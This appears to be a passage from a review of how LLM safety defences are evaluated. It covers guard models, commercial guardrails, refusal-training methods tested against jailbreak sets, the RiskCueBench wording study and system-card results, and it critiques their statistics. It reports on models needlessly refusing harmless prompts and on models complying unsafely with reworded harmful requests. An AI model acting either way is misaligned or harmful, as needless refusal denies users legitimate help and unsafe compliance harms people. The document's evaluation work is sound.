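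SmoothLLM slowed responses the most. It runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt, and on Llama it raised the average response time from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds. Acceptance of harmful prompts fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%. But SmoothLLM is designed to disrupt optimised attack strings, and this test used plain harmful requests, so it was unlikely to show the defence's benefit.

Partial refusal rates can't be compared across the models. For Phi with one defence, the full and partial refusal rates add up to 111%, so the partial rate must include at least some full refusals. For Mistral with Self-Defend, the full rate is 80.8% and the partial rate is zero, so the partial rate excludes full refusals. The table above therefore uses only full refusals, and it probably understates how often the defences fail to give a complete answer.

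Some of the accuracy losses may come from the test itself. Llama's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions when Llama Guard checked its responses, which is close to guessing among ten options. Its accuracy on mathematics didn't change. Llama Guard led to full refusals on only 2.8% of ordinary prompts, so it seems unlikely to have blocked most law questions. A fault in how the test extracted the answers would be a simpler explanation.

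### Commercial guards

Guards sold as a service involve the same trade-off between blocking and answering. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 guard setups, including services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as general-purpose models with moderation instructions. It used five sets of mostly harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are now dated.

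They report F1 scores, which are hard to read here. On a set that contains only harmful prompts, a guard can't raise a false alarm. Its precision is therefore 1, and

F1 = 2 × share caught / (1 + share caught)

share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

Microsoft's Azure guard scored 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful prompts, so it caught about 0.5% of them. On a set of only harmless prompts, the same formula gives the share allowed. Azure scored 1.000 on PHTest, whose harmless prompts sound harmful, so it allowed them all. Amazon's guard scored 0.938 on PHTest but 0.112 on a collection of role-play instructions, so it blocked about 94% of those instructions. On such a set, a score of 0.92 means an error rate of 15%, not 8%.

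Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards they tested. That guard had the highest average score on the five attack sets, 0.935, but the team built three of those sets (SAGE and two new ones). On the other two, ten setups had a higher average than Enkrypt AI's guard.

They argue that reducing risk must make a guard less useful or less convenient, but their results don't support this as a general rule. Enkrypt's service scored higher than the one from Guardrails AI, another company, on all ten sets and was about seven times as fast, so a customer who switched to Enkrypt would lose nothing that the test measured. The rule can hold only for guards already on the Pareto frontier, and comparing finished products, each at one setting, can't establish where that frontier is.

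The more detailed moderation instructions also required the models to give a confidence between 0 and 1. The team could have computed an ECE or a Brier score from its data, but reported neither.

### Three ways to train a refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three training methods on the base versions of three models. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good responses. The reasoning version adds an explanation of why each request is safe or harmful. ORPO trains the model to prefer one response in a pair to the other. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in two sets of jailbreaks and the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the models refused.

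| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
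| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning led to more needless refusals than ORPO on all three models, and to more successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless single out Gemma's 31.6% as ORPO's characteristic failure. ORPO's drawback was instead in general knowledge, where Llama scored 28.5% on 200 questions after ORPO and 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

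The difference in over-refusal may not come from the training method alone. The supervised models learned from 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while ORPO training used 11,179 pairs that seem to come only from the safety dataset. Xue and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples can greatly change over-refusal.

The choice of judge matters even more. The 31.6% refusal rate comes from matching stock refusal phrases. When the team used Llama Guard 3 instead, the rate for the same model was 0.8%, because refusals contain nothing harmful and the guard labels them safe. The team used the guard to measure attack success, but was right to reject it for measuring refusals.

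Their main theoretical claim is an "alignment trilemma", in which no method they tested had three desirable properties at once:

- refusal doesn't depend on a few components of the model
- steering the model towards safety leaves its general ability intact
- developers can correct refusals with small, local edits

This trilemma is not among the three goals of a defence, since none of its properties is attack success, over-refusal or calibration. The evidence for it is also uneven. Gemma after ORPO spread refusal evenly over its components, and steering left its general-knowledge score between 45% and 47%, so it seems to have two of the properties. Nguyen and colleagues still count it as failing to separate safety from ability because it refuses too many harmless prompts, although over-refusal isn't part of their definition. The better evidence against this model is that a small edit, steering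 a single attention head, worked less well than steering whole layers, which cut over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%. The main drawback listed for the reasoning version is longer responses, which is not one of the three properties either.

The result therefore applies to nine trained models and doesn't establish that the properties conflict. The team left out training that combines reasoning with preferences, and methods that generate new responses during training. It also set no thresholds for deciding when a model has a property.

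Nguyen and colleagues report confidence intervals, which the two comparisons above lack. For Gemma after ORPO, the interval for over-refusal is 25.2% to 37.6%. It reflects the choice of prompts but not variation between runs. In two runs of the same model with matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Evaluators who want to compare close results should therefore repeat the whole test, not only resample its prompts.

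### The same intent in different words

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the intent, or because it recognises the intent and answers anyway. Developers would repair these faults differently, but an attack success rate combines them. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents RiskCueBench, built in October 2026 to measure them separately. "Miscalibration" in the title refers to refusals that change with the wording of a request, not to probabilities.

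The benchmark contains 120 harmful intents and 160 control prompts. Each intent is written in four versions, with abstract or specific wording and with or without an explicit warning sign. Each of 25 models first describes what a prompt asks for, and three language models score the description from 0 to 4. In a separate run, the model answers the prompt as an assistant. The main analysis compares abstract and specific versions only where the model scored at least 3 on both, which leaves 2,335 of 3,000 pairs.

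In these pairs, specific wording lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points and raised the rate of unsafe cooperation by 10.7 points. The model stopped refusing in 451 pairs, and the net change implies that it started refusing in about 42 others.

Wang and colleagues give two 95% intervals for the fall in refusals, 6.8 to 30.8 points and 15.9 to 19.2 points. Treating all 2,335 pairs as independent gives almost exactly the narrower interval. But the pairs come from only 24 models, since one of the 25 had no qualifying pairs, and the fall varied greatly between model families. Refusals fell by 70 points in Gemma, 28 in Qwen and 6 in DeepSeek, and didn't fall at all in GPT-OSS, Mistral or Llama. The wider interval is therefore the better guide to what would happen with other models.

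The effect also shrinks when the test of understanding is stricter. Among the 766 pairs in which the model described both versions perfectly, refusals fell by 6.4 points, and the interval reaches zero. Some of the main effect may therefore come from models that only partly understood one of the prompts. The smaller figure doesn't prove this, because the 766 pairs may also cover a different mix of models and intents.

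Refusal may not always have been the better response, because the team left operational detail out of the harmful prompts to keep the benchmark safe to publish. In one sanitised example, the model has to evaluate whether a request for restricted records should count as risky, which it can do helpfully without causing harm. The rise in unsafe cooperation is better evidence of a safety problem than the fall in refusals, but it is less certain because it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

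Models needlessly refused one of 2,000 harmless controls, but these controls are a poor test of over-refusal because they were easy. The examples are requests such as how to review access permissions for an authorised audit.

Two people also labelled 400 of the records, and a third settled their disagreements. The table compares the resulting labels with the benchmark's. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

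| Label | Agreement with people (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model understood the intent (yes or no) | 87.1 | 0.74 |
| Refusal | 77.3 | 0.57 |
| Unsafe cooperation | 76.5 | 0.53 |
| Understanding, from 0 to 4 | 59.3 | 0.47 |
| Overall safety, from 0 to 4 | 40.4 | 0.27 |

The team chose many borderline records for this check, so agreement on the whole benchmark is probably higher. Even so, the labels limit which comparisons are meaningful. If they make the same errors on responses to both wordings, the formula for an imperfect judge gives

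measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Labelling errors make the effect look smaller than it is. If the labels are 77.3% accurate on both refusals and non-refusals, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is 0.546, so a measured fall of 17.5 points would mean a true fall of 17.5 / 0.546, or about 32 points.

If the labelling errors depend on the wording of the prompts, they can make a model's behaviour appear to change when it hasn't. For example, if a model refuses half of the prompts in both versions, but the labels catch 90% of refusals after abstract prompts and 80% after specific ones, the measured refusal rate falls by five points, assuming equal false alarms. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of Kimi and DeepSeek, whose refusals fell by 7 and 6 points, but it couldn't explain the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS. Comparisons based on the overall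 safety score need the most caution, since the benchmark's scores matched the human scores less than half the time.

### Anthropic's system cards

Developers can test a complete product in a way that outside researchers often can't, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests but responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses and among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

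Some of these results don't describe the deployed product, because Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The production system also includes classifiers, and Anthropic has temporarily set a wider safety margin for those that screen for cyber misuse while it works to reduce their false alarms. A refusal can therefore come from a classifier rather than the model.

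The gap is clearest for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, but Fable 5.1 has classifiers that still block some harmless or borderline uses. Mythos's low over-refusal rate was measured without these classifiers, so it doesn't show how often Fable will refuse harmless requests. Low over-refusal with the classifiers off and low attack success with them on also don't show that one configuration achieves both.

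Factual confidence needs its own measurement on the same configuration. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but a model that makes fewer false statements may still state the remaining ones too confidently. The reported results therefore don't cover harmful compliance, needless refusals and factual confidence together for a single deployed configuration.

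Two of the agent test results look like shifts in the threshold for refusing. In tests of cyber-related coding, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Neither result shows whether the newer model is better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

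In November 2026, Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's cyber and biology safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's and block fewer requests unnecessarily. If both claims hold for the same settings, the new safeguards would be better on one goal and no worse on the other.

### Averages, dominance and limits

Reducing a joint test to one score can hide poor performance on attacks. The Azure guard's average F1 score was 0.96 on the five mostly harmless sets and 0.37 on the attack sets, while NeMo Guard averaged 0.86 and 0.93. If an operator weights these averages by traffic in which 5% of prompts are harmful, Azure gets 0.93 and NeMo Guard gets 0.87. The operator would then choose Azure, which missed almost every prompt in SAGE, because weighting by traffic treats a missed attack as no worse than a needless refusal.

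Comparing systems by dominance doesn't require weighting the goals. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so no dominated system lies on the Pareto frontier. On attack success and over-refusal, ORPO dominates supervised fine-tuning for Llama, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. For Gemma, the over-refusal intervals overlap, so the data don't rule out a small advantage for supervised fine-tuning on that goal. Dominance also depends on which goals are tested. ORPO scored lower than supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge for Llama, so it no longer dominates when general knowledge is added as a goal.

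Dominance often leaves several systems, and an operator can then apply limits. Suppose that an operator who uses Gemma will accept at most 10% attack success on WildJailbreak and 5% over-refusal on XSTest:

| Training | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Average (%) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.2 | 36.0 | 40.1 | No |
| With reasoning | 38.6 | 0.8 | 19.7 | No |
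| ORPO | 3.4 | 31.6 | 17.5 | No |

Judged by the average, ORPO is slightly better than training with reasoning, and both look acceptable next to supervised fine-tuning. The limits are more useful because they show that none of the three models is ready and what each needs to improve. The ORPO model has to refuse far fewer harmless prompts, and the reasoning model has to resist far more attacks.

An operator should set the limits before seeing the results and compare them with the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. An observed attack success rate of 9% doesn't meet a 10% limit if the interval extends to 12%. The same rule can cover calibration, with one limit for the harm score and another for confidence in answers. The operator can't count a defence as meeting either calibration limit if its developers haven't measured calibration, however well it blocks attacks and answers harmless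 requests.
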